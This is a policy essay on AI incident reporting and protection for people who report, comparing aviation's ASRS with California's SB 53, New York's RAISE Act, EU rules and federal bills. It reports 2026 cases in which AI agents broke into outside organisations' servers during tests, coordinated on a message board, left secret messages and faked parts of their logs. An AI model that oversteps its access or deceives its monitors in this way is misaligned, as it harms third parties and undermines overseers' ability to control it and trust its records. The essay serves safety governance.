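An engineer may fear losing her job, as a nurse might, but she may also have a lot of money tied up in the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because they cover reports of illegal conduct and the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

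In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way her former colleagues may have become more cautious about raising concerns.

These are all cases of whistleblowing or dissent against the company, so they are weak evidence of how a developer would treat an engineer who admitted her own mistake. The developer might treat her much better, because it has good reasons to want to know about the mistake.

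The engineer's team may be less welcoming of a report if it has a launch date to meet, since the report could delay months of other people's work. The company may also have reasons not to tell outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lists regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing ground to competitors. The engineer, the team or the company can each keep an event from the public by staying silent. ASRS avoids some of this problem because a pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline.

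### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

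- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
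- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A near miss is therefore reportable only if it involves deception that meets every part of a long definition. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk until somebody has investigated it. The law makes reporting conditional on that finding, even though the report is supposed to help establish it.

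Part of the explanation may be that lawmakers had a different kind of incident in mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which helped shape the law, recommended incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, but the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. SB 53 does cover a developer's internal use of its models, though its thresholds are better suited to disasters than to warning signs.

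Reporting an incident gives a company no immunity. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and the same amount from one that has not followed its own published safety framework. An honest incident report might reveal that the developer broke its framework, and the law has no equivalent of the FAA's use restriction to stop the report from being used as evidence. The penalty for not reporting is also small, because it applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million and so can never exceed 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a single violation.

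Developers submit their reports confidentially, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. The Office of Emergency Services collects the reports and the Attorney General brings the lawsuits, a little like the division between NASA and the FAA. But the office may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government without removing names. Only its annual summaries for the legislature and governor, which begin in 2027, must be anonymised.

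### What the law offers employees

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The executive OpenAI dismissed in January had raised concerns about child safety, which probably would not meet that definition of danger.

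If an employee sues and shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule helps a whistleblower who has done nothing wrong more than it helps an engineer who reports a danger she helped to create, because the engineer's own mistake may give the company an independent reason to dismiss her.

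Large developers must also run an internal channel through which these employees can raise concerns anonymously. Every month, the company must update anyone who raises a concern on its investigation and response. Every quarter, it must share each disclosure with its officers and directors, but not with anyone the disclosure accuses. If companies comply, employees will get much better feedback than most English hospital staff reported getting. But the channel is only for dangers and violations on the scale the law covers, so an engineer who wants to admit a small mistake needs another way to report it.

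### New York, Europe and Congress

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may share them with the state's Attorney General, who enforces the law. Because their reports can reach the law's enforcer, developers are in a position close to that of pilots under the FAA's own programme in 1975.

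New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so New York's shorter deadline does not lead to more reports of near misses. But the New York office can write regulations requiring additional reports, which may let it cover near misses without a new law.

In Europe, the AI Act's code of practice sets more detailed terms for companies that sign it. According to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, signatories must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the chain of events and the root cause, whereas California requires little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Reports under the code must also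 state the harm caused and the parties affected, so the code seems to be written for events that have already hurt someone. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, but these rules protect them only from retaliation, not from the consequences of their own errors.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. This protection is broader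 than California's and would cover disclosures made before anyone is hurt.

| Rule | Deadline for the company | Do near misses count? | Protection for a person who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some deception by a model | No retaliation against certain safety staff |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only some deception by a model | None in Wiley's summary |
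| EU code of practice and AI Act | 2 to 15 days | Probably not | No retaliation for reporting breaches |
| Federal whistleblower bill (pending) | None | Staff could disclose some dangers before harm | No retaliation |

None of these rules would give a person immunity for a mistake that she reported herself.

Other federal bills deal with reports from companies. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a voluntary reporting system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House that month, would require developers to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. It would also replace state laws on frontier safety, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since been rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only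 weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### One engineer's mistake

Suppose an engineer tests a model and forgets to cut off its internet access. The model logs in to another company's server, finds nothing useful and logs out. Only the engineer notices, the next morning. The table shows whether her employer would have to tell the authorities in California or New York, and how the answer would change if something else had also happened.

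| What else happened | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| The model copied customers' private data | No, unless the damage reached a catastrophic scale |
| The model changed its own logs to deceive the developer | Only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| The server belonged to a hospital, and a patient was injured | Yes, if this counts as losing control of the model |

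The law gives the engineer in the top row no reason to speak and no protection if she does. SB 53 may not cover her job, and even if it does, a single badly configured test is unlikely to convince a court that the company posed a catastrophic danger. Whether she tells her manager therefore depends on how she expects the manager to respond.

AI developers have published little to reassure staff who might report their own mistakes. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans, on-call staff and escalation thresholds. These help once the company knows that something has gone wrong, but they do not tell an engineer whether she can safely admit to causing it. Developers may have unpublished internal rules on this.

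Most of the reports OpenAI and Anthropic did publish were about criminals, foreign governments and others misusing their models. This resembles the first stage of reporting that Traficom describes in aviation, when people mostly report others.

### The Frontier Model Forum's case for voluntary sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes mandatory incident reports, which a company sends to the authorities after a defined event, from information that developers exchange voluntarily. It argues that near misses and other early warnings are generally better suited to voluntary exchange. If the law required reports of every anomaly, regulators might miss the serious ones. And if sharing a warning with other developers could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies would share less.

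Experience in aviation partly supports this. Reynard also thought that compulsory reports would be less detailed, and pilots distrusted the FAA's own scheme. But the forum represents the companies that a broader law would bind, and so has an interest in the conclusion. Mandatory and voluntary reporting also coexist in aviation, where European law requires some reports and leaves others voluntary.

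The forum's own exchange is also much narrower than ASRS. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate those models, and dangerous capabilities. An engineer's forgotten internet connection does not clearly fit any of these categories. Because the members are companies, an engineer's report reaches the exchange only if her employer decides to pass it on. The forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but gives no figures that would let an outsider check.

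The break-ins of 2026 would have been a good test of the agreement. Anthropic's models were breaching outside organisations during tests as early as April, and OpenAI detected irregular activity among its agents in May. Both companies belonged to the forum. A warning from either might have led the other to check its test environments sooner. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company gave one, because the forum has described the categories of information its members share but not the exchanges themselves.

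### Hugging Face spoke first

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. The company had recorded more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. On 21 July, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. No law clearly required OpenAI to disclose this, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence than an engineer whose mistake nobody else has noticed.

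Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This was reasonable given what the public then knew, because nobody had died or been injured, and Arnold and Llerena had noted in July that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

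Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation. Around 1,200 agents had found a message board and used it to communicate, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR also found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This evidence makes it much easier to argue that the agents had deceived their developer to get around its monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke deception. The state could still say that the attack did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. But Snow answered before the most relevant evidence was public, which illustrates the problem with requiring a developer to classify an incident before anyone has investigated it.

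Limits on the investigation also reduced what could be learned from it. OpenAI voluntarily gave the researchers access but restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious the security failures were, or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that had supported stricter legislation, said that OpenAI had seen red flags and continued "business as usual". He may be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether staff ignored a warning or failed to recognise one without knowing what they saw in May and how they interpreted it.

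### Anthropic's and OpenAI's other disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Some of the breaches dated from April, at least three months before the disclosure.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of a willingness to report than OpenAI's, because no victim had publicly accused Anthropic first, as far as the published accounts show. But it came nine days after OpenAI's admission, and the Hugging Face attack may have prompted Anthropic to look through its old tests, or made it more worried that somebody else would. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers may find it easier to admit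 a failure after another developer has done so, because they no longer stand out.

In a third case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and 40 days after finding out. Before that, the access may have gone unnoticed for at least the whole of July. Protection for staff might have shortened this earlier period if an engineer had seen something and kept quiet, but not if no one had seen it. Once OpenAI knew, the company decided when to tell the government.

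A 72-hour rule like New York's would have required much quicker notice, but only if the event had met the rule's definition of a reportable incident. Access to files without injury or catastrophic damage probably would not have met it.

### Do inquiries punish disclosure or produce it?

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

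A developer watching this could conclude that admitting a failure mainly attracts investigators. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study what the agents had done but not how the company had responded. That limit is consistent with this worry, since a company expecting a lawsuit might set it, but OpenAI might also have wanted to avoid embarrassment or to get the findings out quickly.

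The order of events suggests that pressure helped bring about disclosure. OpenAI admitted responsibility after Hugging Face had gone public, and Anthropic and Meta followed. Developers disclosed more break-ins in September, including some involving government websites, while the inquiries were under way. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter bill in 2024, had asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

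This is weak evidence, because outsiders can't see the incidents that companies decided not to disclose. Companies may be reporting only the "comfortable" ones, as Dutch air traffic controllers did after the Schiphol prosecution.

Under the earlier model of the decision to report, inquiries could either discourage or encourage disclosure. If investigators pursue only companies that come forward, they make reporting riskier and leave silence as safe as before. Silence becomes riskier if they also pursue incidents that victims or journalists uncover. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents had hijacked a German website. Cases like this probably encourage disclosure more than a fine of $1 million does.

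Individual engineers, however, have a reason to write less about what went wrong if investigators looking into their company can demand their messages, and those messages can get somebody dismissed or prosecuted. Investigators can put pressure on a company without using an employee's own account against her, just as aviation regulators avoid using reports to NASA against the people who file them. No current AI law requires investigators to protect employees' accounts in this way, but an aviation-style scheme for developers would have to.

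### How much goes unreported

No public evidence shows how much AI misbehaviour goes unreported by staff to their employers or by developers to governments. The disclosures of 2026 show only that serious incidents can remain unknown to the public for weeks or months. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

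Researchers could learn more about how much AI misbehaviour staff report by adapting the chart reviews that inspectors used in American hospitals. Developers can record what their agents do, so an outside reviewer could take a random sample of tests, look for unauthorised conduct and check how much of it staff had reported. METR and Redwood did not do this, because OpenAI had them examine a period around a known attack. Reviewers would also need to check the logs against other evidence, such as network records, because the agents in that attack faked some of their logs.

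California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents will not provide the missing figure, because it will cover only incidents that a developer or a member of the public reported and the Office of Emergency Services then reviewed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a review of SB 53 a year after it passed, supports the law but concludes that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If the summary lists no incidents, developers may have had a safe year, their incidents may have fallen below the threshold, or somebody may have kept quiet.

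## What an aviation-style reporting scheme for AI developers would need

Proposals to copy aviation's reporting system for AI predate the break-ins of 2026. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, who collected early writing on the subject, quote a 2023 article by Shrishak that proposed a scheme for reporting AI near misses, much like the one NASA runs for aviation. Reporting should be voluntary and confidential and take little effort, and reporters should get limited immunity from fines. A trusted third party would keep the database and give each reporter proof of filing before removing the name.

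In a 2023 survey quoted in the same collection, 96 percent of 51 experts agreed that AI developers should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. But American railways have tried to copy ASRS with much less success than aviation, and AI developers differ from airlines in ways that affect almost every part of the scheme.

### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It describes any reporting system in terms of seven design choices. The table applies these to ASRS and to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

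| Design choice | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: learning or accountability | Learning | Mostly accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Aviation workers, to NASA | Mainly developers, to a state emergency office |
| Type of incident: safety, security or rights | Mostly safety | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed, from hazard to harm | Hazards and near misses | Mostly actual harm |
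| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then anonymous | Confidential, but officials may share names |
| What follows a report | Alerts and published lessons | Annual summaries and possible lawsuits |

Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite choices. Fines, for example, hold people to account but deter voluntary reports. Governments that want both may therefore need separate systems.

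They also doubt that ASRS is the right model for AI. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme for railways. NASA runs that one too, but having NASA receive the reports was not enough to secure wide participation. Only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

The figure counts companies, so it doesn't show what share of railway workers could use the scheme. The scheme relied on employers to join, whereas a pilot can write to NASA whether or not her airline approves. An AI scheme that relied on developers to join could fail in the same way. Accepting reports from any employee would be safer, but it would require a law overriding confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports.

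### Finding an equivalent of NASA

NASA understood aviation and had no power to punish pilots. It is hard to name an equivalent body for AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says government recipients should have strong information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. The last requirement is a problem, because a body with the authority to act against developers would be more like the FAA than NASA. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, inspired partly by ASRS, which could avoid this problem if it had no enforcement role.

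Technology companies have proposed running a scheme themselves. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses and turn them into guidance. Contributors to the draft included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report any case in which an AI system got into someone else's systems without authorisation. That requirement would have covered the 2026 break-ins much more clearly than SB 53 does.

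In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects that the SAFE draft has no equivalent of NASA. He once reported himself to ASRS after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction and he flew into airspace he had been told to avoid. He trusted NASA with the report because it was a public body with no commercial stake. SAFE would be built around its member organisations, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

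Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and spread the lessons, but without access to confidential reports. This would make SAFE more legitimate, but it wouldn't solve the engineer's problem, because her employer could be a member of SAFE. The engineer would be better served by a public body that has no power to fine anyone, employs people who can read an AI system's logs, and has a budget that the developers don't control.

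### What a report can give away

ASRS analysts can hide a pilot among thousands of others by deleting a few details, but frontier AI developers are harder to anonymise because there are so few of them. With five developers, a reader would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the company even from a blank report. A July 2026 report describing more than a thousand agents sharing an unauthorised message board would have narrowed the candidates to the very few companies able to run such a test. Kolt and colleagues accept that readers may be able to identify a developer from the evaluations it ran.

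*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing narrative with categories broad enough that each contains enough reports, but a scheme for frontier developers might receive too few to fill them. Suppose it receives 30 reports a year and publishes only the kind of system, the cause and the outcome for each. With four kinds of system, five causes and three outcomes, there are 60 possible combinations. If reports were spread randomly among them, about 60 percent would be the only report in their combination. Real reports would cluster around common causes, which would make routine mistakes harder to trace but leave unusual ones exposed.

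Broad categories also remove the details that make a report useful. A report reduced to "Human error, no harm" would not have warned TWA about the chart for Dulles. It would be better for the recipient to keep the full report and publish the lesson separately, perhaps months later and combined with similar cases. A lesson such as "Before starting a test, check that it cannot reach the internet" helps every developer without identifying the one that reported the incident.

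Reports may also contain secrets. A developer won't want competitors to learn how it trains its models, and an account of how an agent escaped may teach criminals to use the same software flaw. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe the dangerous behaviour to one another but leave out the model's design and training data. The organisation receiving the reports could also withhold details of a flaw until someone has fixed it. It would need very good security, because a collection of the industry's worst failures would attract attackers.

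Commercial embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy. Accascina suggests that reports should stay confidential but their lessons should be published, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, and that the company involved should not be the only judge of whether publication is safe.

### When other people bear the risk

Accascina writes that people disclose problems when they believe it will make things safer, "including for themselves". A pilot who reports a misleading chart may save her own life, but a developer that reports a failed test mostly helps its competitors and the public, while only the developer's reputation suffers.

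A developer may gain financially from leaving a danger in place. In an invented example, a safeguard costs a developer $10 million in delays and reduces the expected damage from its tests by $25 million. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage, the developer saves only $2.5 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the safeguard. An airline can face a similar temptation, but its pilots have a strong reason to object because they are on the aircraft.

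Developers share some risk, because a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. This gives each a reason to learn about its competitors' mistakes, but less reason to admit its own. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute information should receive it. They also suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Both ideas would give developers more reason to report, but a company could still share its harmless incidents and withhold the worst.

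Many failures also start with management decisions, such as setting a launch date that leaves no time to check a test. The manager may not regard this as an error, and an engineer who reports it is accusing her boss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that report forms suggest possible causes, including governance failures. This would make it easier for an engineer to mention the deadline as well as her own mistake. But the form won't contain the manager's emails, so for serious cases the scheme needs investigators who can demand documents.

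### Immunity for employees

Pilots value the FAA's waiver because the FAA can suspend their certificates. AI engineers don't need a licence, so a regulator's promise not to punish them matters much less to them. The main threat to an engineer is her employer, which can dismiss her and may control shares worth more than her salary.

Removing an employee's name from a report to an outside body will not hide her from her employer, which can probably tell from its own logs who set up the test. She needs a binding promise from the company not to punish her for reporting. American airlines make such promises through Aviation Safety Action Programs, usually agreed with a union, but Wei and Heim point out that unions barely exist in the AI industry. Europe's aviation regulation is a better model, since it forbids employers to penalise staff for what they report.

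Current company policies offer less protection than an aviation-style scheme would need. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer's policy let any employee raise concerns about violations of its safety framework but did not guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation.

A useful promise would give employees two protections. First, the company could never use an employee's report as evidence against her. Second, it could not dismiss her, cut her pay or withhold her shares for an inadvertent mistake she reported promptly, even if it could prove the mistake from its logs. It could still retrain her or have a colleague check her next test. The second protection would not cover deliberate violations or recklessness, and her peers could apply the substitution test in doubtful cases.

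The scheme should also adapt the ASRS exclusion for crimes so that it depends on what the people involved intended. Breaking into a server is a crime when a person does it on purpose, so a badly drafted exclusion could cover every AI break-in.

This immunity would weaken deterrence only slightly as long as the company remains accountable. The company decides how many people check a test and how much time they have, and the threat of a fine gives it a reason to decide carefully.

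### Immunity for companies

There is a reasonable case for protecting companies as well. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that firms that suffer cyberattacks sometimes hide the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and finds no reason to expect AI to be different. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect a lawsuit. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results might discourage some developers from testing rigorously. They propose safe harbours, which would protect developers from legal liability arising from their reports, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

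Chatzipanagiotis argues that the European Union should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigation authorities, as aviation does (summarised in Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). Ansari warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate institutions, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Aviation protects what people say in a report, but the incident itself can still be investigated and lead to lawsuits. An AI scheme could protect reports in the same way and still hold developers responsible for the damage they cause.

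The main objection to company immunity is that it could shield negligence. A developer could test carelessly, report each escape and never pay damages. In the invented example above, liability would make the $10 million safeguard worth buying. There is also some evidence that accountability works. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 percent, possibly by deterring unsafe practices.

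Immunity would also be politically difficult. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity pilots get, especially after weeks of news about escaped agents. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft on radar without waiting for a report, while an AI oversight body would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

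The FAA may have its own radar evidence, but most of the evidence about an AI test is on the developer's computers. If a use restriction covered everything a company attached to its report, the company could protect its most damaging documents by submitting them. American patient-safety law avoids this by leaving the original medical record outside the privilege, and an AI scheme could do the same for logs, settings and emails.

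The developer would also have to keep those records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many AI developers keep data only briefly or not at all. SAFE's draft would require members to preserve the instructions an agent received, the actions it took and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software surrounding an agent could serve as its flight recorder.

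If the original records are available, restricting the use of reports without waiving penalties would answer much of the objection about negligence. The regulator could not use a company's report against it, but could still fine the company after learning of the event from another source and proving a violation from the logs.

A waiver of penalties could give companies a further reason to report. It would cover only near misses that the company itself reported within a few days, and it would not stop anyone from claiming compensation. The waiver would let luck affect the penalty, which Marx opposes, because a company could be fined for a careless test that caused harm but not for the same test if it happened to cause none. It is still defensible because a near miss leaves no victim to compensate, and outsiders may learn of it only through the company's report.

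SAFE offers companies neither protection. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The companies were responding to a draft, before any of them had to report an expensive failure.

### Which incidents companies must report

The case for voluntary reporting is much weaker when somebody is harmed. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose combining three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. They argue that each channel has gaps when used alone, and that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare left some incidents unreported and produced data that researchers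 could not compare.

A combination of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting suits AI well. Mandatory reporting would require developers to disclose injuries, and voluntary reporting could capture the far more common events that hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm. Public reporting would partly make up for AI's lack of an equivalent to aviation radar, since the owner of a server may notice an attack before the developer does.

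The legal definition of a reportable incident needs careful drafting, because companies look for ways around it. Kesari also studied states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, where companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to explain in writing, before releasing a system, why it does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that explanation would count as an incident. A similar rule for testing would cover events that hurt nobody. If a developer had claimed that its tests ran offline, an open internet connection would be reportable whatever the agent did with it. Nobody would first have to decide whether the event increased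 catastrophic risk, as they must for deception under SB 53. But developers could write claims too vague for any event to contradict.

### Investigating and replying

A scheme for a handful of AI developers might receive a few reports each week, so it could investigate most of them if it could hire people with the right skills. This would be a big advantage over ASRS, where NASA receives far more reports than it can study closely.

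Investigating an AI incident may take months, because the people involved often don't know at first why the system behaved as it did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends an initial report, follow-ups and a final report, linked by a reference number, with each answer in the initial report marked as known, estimated or unknown. NASA loses contact with its reporters, but an AI scheme could give each reporter a secret code for adding information, answering questions and reading what happened as a result. The recipient would not have to keep the reporter's name.

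One scheme may not suit everyone. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, as Wei and Heim (2025) note in a longer version of their study. Engineers, outside testers and cloud companies see different parts of an AI failure, so they may need different forms. But if each form went to a separate office, staff might not notice that two reports described the same event.

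The lessons also have to reach people outside the scheme. Under Kolt and colleagues' rule that only contributors receive information, a small company or volunteer project might never hear of a danger that the largest developers already understood. A reasonable compromise would give contributors the detailed findings and publish the basic precautions for everyone.

### A test left connected to the internet

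Suppose a country has adopted the arrangements described above. Reports go to a public office with no power to punish, and neither employers nor regulators can use a report against the person or company that filed it. Employees get a waiver for inadvertent mistakes they report within 10 days, as pilots do. Companies get a waiver for near misses they report within four business days, SAFE's proposed deadline for an initial report.

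One evening, an engineer sets up a test of how well an AI agent finds weaknesses in software. She copies the settings from an older test that needed the internet to download a program, and forgets to turn the connection off. The agent is supposed to attack a dummy server, but it also finds a shipping company's real server, sends it several hundred requests, fails to get in and stops. The engineer notices the outside address in the log the next morning.

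She disconnects the test, tells her manager and writes to the reporting office. The log shows that the connection was open, but only she can explain why she thought it was closed. She had relied on the label "isolated" on the setup screen, which had been copied with the settings and which no software had checked.

Her manager files his own report, because the waiver protects only the person who files. He had brought the deadline forward by a week and approved the test without looking at the settings, a step that was not on the team's checklist.

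The company saves the logs, tells the shipping company and sends the office an initial report. It knows when the agent made its requests, but does not yet know whether other tests used the same settings. Under SAFE's draft rules, the company would have to report the event even if the agent had believed the server was part of the test.

| Who | What they report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
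| Engineer | Copied settings and a misleading label | Her manager and the reporting office | No discipline, though she may need retraining |
| Manager | A shorter deadline and an approval without a check | The company's safety team and the reporting office | No discipline, though he may need retraining |
| Company | What the agent did, the cause and the planned fix | The shipping company and the reporting office | No fine, but its logs and emails remain available as evidence |

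The company finds two more tests with the same fault. It changes the software so that no test can start if it can reach an outside address, because a reminder to check the settings would be a weak fix. The company reports the change within 90 days, the limit in SAFE's draft.

The office has already received a similar report from another developer. It sends all developers a warning about copied settings, and later publishes the advice without giving the type or date of the test. Combining the two cases also makes it harder to identify either developer. The shipping company is still free to tell the press what happened, so the developer can't rely on the event staying secret.

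### The manager had been warned twice

Now suppose two team members had emailed the manager, one in March and one in May, to warn him that copied settings could leave a test online. Both times he replied that an automatic check would take two weeks to build and would have to wait until after the launch.

The warnings hardly change the engineer's position. Her mistake was still inadvertent, and they support her case that the setup made it likely. Even if she had sent one of the warnings herself, knowing the mistake was easy to make would not mean she made it on purpose.

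The manager loses the waiver because he chose to leave the fault in place, even though he didn't intend to leave this particular test online. Whether he deserves punishment depends on how serious he thought the danger was, whether he had the staff to build the check, and whether he told anyone above him. If most managers at the company would have put the launch first, dismissing him would not fix the cause.

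The company still can't use his report against him, but it can use his emails, so he has little reason to mention the warnings. The office will probably hear about them only from the employees who sent them, who are close to being whistleblowers. Immunity for their own mistakes would not help these employees much, so they need protection from retaliation.

The law often treats what a manager learns at work as known to the company, so the company should lose its waiver too. If the company had broken a rule on isolating tests, the regulator could fine it using the logs and emails as evidence. But the regulator would have to learn of the event from the shipping company, an employee or someone else, because the reporting office would not pass on the report. If nobody told the regulator, the company would escape any penalty despite having ignored two warnings.

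That is a drawback of the use restriction. The office could avoid it by telling the regulator whenever a report mentioned ignored warnings, but companies would soon leave such warnings out of their reports, and managers might ask staff to raise concerns in person instead of by email. For a near miss, it is probably better to let the company escape a fine and get the fault fixed.

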